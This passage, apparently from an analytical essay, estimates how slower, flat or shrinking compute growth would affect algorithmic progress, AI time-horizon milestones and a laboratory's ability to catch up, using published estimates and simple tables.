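The exception was the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. In small training runs, it needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM needed to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that, at that scale, the early Transformer was about 350 times as efficient as the LSTM.

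A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data also helped mainly in large training runs. In their reconstruction, all the inventions together made training 3,360 times as efficient, a gain of nearly 12 doublings. More than 10 of those doublings came from the Transformer and the new rule. With a very small training budget, the total gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

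Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from buying more chips. A series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same algorithm seems to become 63 percent more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but no more efficient when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

The figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues make the difference between the trends a quarter larger or smaller, the two large changes still account for most of the gain. But they ran no experiments on data selection, and they covered inventions only through 2023, before reasoning models. Their result, though strong evidence about the Transformer, is therefore weaker evidence about future discoveries.

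Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what could follow for a laboratory whose compute has stopped growing. If C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, then

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) stands for the smaller of the two, so better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. Let T stay at 10:

| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
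| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability under either rule. Under the second rule, raising A from 10 to 100 adds nothing. The research loop then stops too, because the AI researchers' discoveries no longer produce a better model, however many they make.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a small run. University researchers already look for such methods to some extent, and the search would shift further toward them if compute stopped growing for a long time or if somebody set an AI to improve itself on fixed hardware.

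That is plausible, but nobody has shown how much there is to find. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an important invention can look unremarkable in a small test. A laboratory short of compute might therefore overlook the next Transformer. Their work partly answers this worry, since they detected the Transformer's growing advantage by following the trend across tiny models of several sizes. Confirming such a trend would still take a large training run.

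### A forecast of the delay

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated how much later AI would reach certain milestones if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. They assume that neither human nor AI labour limits research, which rules out acceleration on fixed compute. Because compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, halving the growth rate of compute in the model eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

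The figures for future compute come from OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute keeps growing at about its previous rate until 2028, then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
| --- | --- |
| One-week tasks, half of attempts succeed | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, half of attempts succeed | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
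| One-month tasks, 80 percent of attempts succeed | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The delays would also be longer if extra compute brought diminishing returns. In a version that allows for this, the delay for one-week tasks is seven years instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Time horizons rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. But they didn't add AI researchers, whose number can grow through better algorithms alone, so this check doesn't address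 the main objection.

The forecast can't be tested until its predicted slowdown begins in about 2028. However, it started from a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, and in data since 2023 that length has doubled every 131 days. If the faster pace continued, AI would manage one-month tasks between late 2027 and the middle of 2028, before the slowdown could cause much delay.

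The assumption that progress moves in step with compute has also become harder to defend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent speedup at Anthropic. Compute for experiments may have grown faster, which would fit the model. But METR guesses that most of the speedup now comes from AI assistance, a form of labour that the model leaves out.

### Slower growth, no growth and decline

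This rough calculation compares three ways compute might depart from its trend. It starts with a laboratory whose compute and algorithmic efficiency have each been tripling every year, as in the earlier calibration. It follows Whitfill and colleagues in assuming that experimental compute is the only input to research. Each unit of compute adds the same amount to efficiency, so a laboratory with flat compute adds about 1.1 times its starting efficiency every year. The number of AI researchers is compute multiplied by efficiency. The table shows the results after three years as multiples of their starting levels.

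| What happens to compute | Compute for experiments | Algorithmic efficiency | AI researchers that can run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triples every year (the old trend) | 27 | 27 | 729 |
| Grows by 50 percent a year | 3.4 | 7.4 | 25 |
| Stays flat | 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Shrinks by 10 percent a year | 0.7 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

If computing power grows more slowly, the laboratory can still run more experiments each year. It can also train larger models, so it gets some benefit from algorithms that need scale. Progress is much slower than on the old trend, but researchers don't have to change how they work.

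If compute stays flat, a laboratory that runs larger experiments can run fewer of them. The AI workforce still grows more than fourfold, but the extra copies use chips that could otherwise run experiments, and the first systems able to do all the research may need a lot of compute. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

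If the laboratory can't replace worn-out chips, its compute shrinks, so it can run fewer experiments each year and may no longer be able to repeat its largest training run. Even so, the number of AI researchers almost triples in this example because efficiency improves faster than the chips wear out. That would change if ideas became much harder to find, or if the laboratory had to sell chips to pay its debts.

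If computing power stayed flat but AI did all the research and experiments never limited it, the same laboratory's efficiency would keep tripling every year. It would be 27 times as high after three years, rather than 4.3 times. With a slightly higher return to research, the growth rate would rise over time.

Tadepalli's simulations, about half of which accelerate, come close to this optimistic case. The result depends mostly on how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerate, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. He leaves out limits on experiments, and including them could only lower these shares.

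### Catching up when the money returns

A laboratory that gets its funding back doesn't have to repeat the research it did before or during the gap. In the flat case above, suppose compute returns to the old trend immediately after the three years. Compute multiplied by efficiency is then 27 × 4.3, or about 116 times the starting level, compared with 729 times if the gap had not happened. This product grew ninefold a year before the gap, so the laboratory is about 10 months behind. The lag is about 7 months after slower growth and 11 months after the decline.

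Getting the compute back is the harder part. The laboratory would need 8 times as much as it had at the end of the slow-growth years, 27 times as much after the flat years and 37 times as much after the decline. If it were the only laboratory short of compute, it could rent chips from companies that had kept building, and would then be fairly likely to catch up quickly.

An industry-wide gap in compute growth would also hurt chip makers. Suppose an industry has 100 units of compute and replaces 10 of them each year. It buys 210 units in a year when its compute triples, 60 when its compute grows by half, and only 10 when there is no growth. Going from tripling to no growth therefore cuts orders by 95 percent, even though no compute has been lost. Chip makers that had closed factories or cancelled new ones would need years to expand again, so catch-up is most likely after a period of slower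 growth and least likely after a decline.

Once the chips arrived, capability could rise suddenly. In the extreme example, a laboratory with T = 10 and A = 100 has a capability of 100, because it can't use most of what it knows. If funding returns and T rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000, which is 100 times as much capability from 10 times as much compute. A laboratory that had spent the wait finding algorithms for small training runs would see a smaller jump, but it would have made more progress in the meantime.
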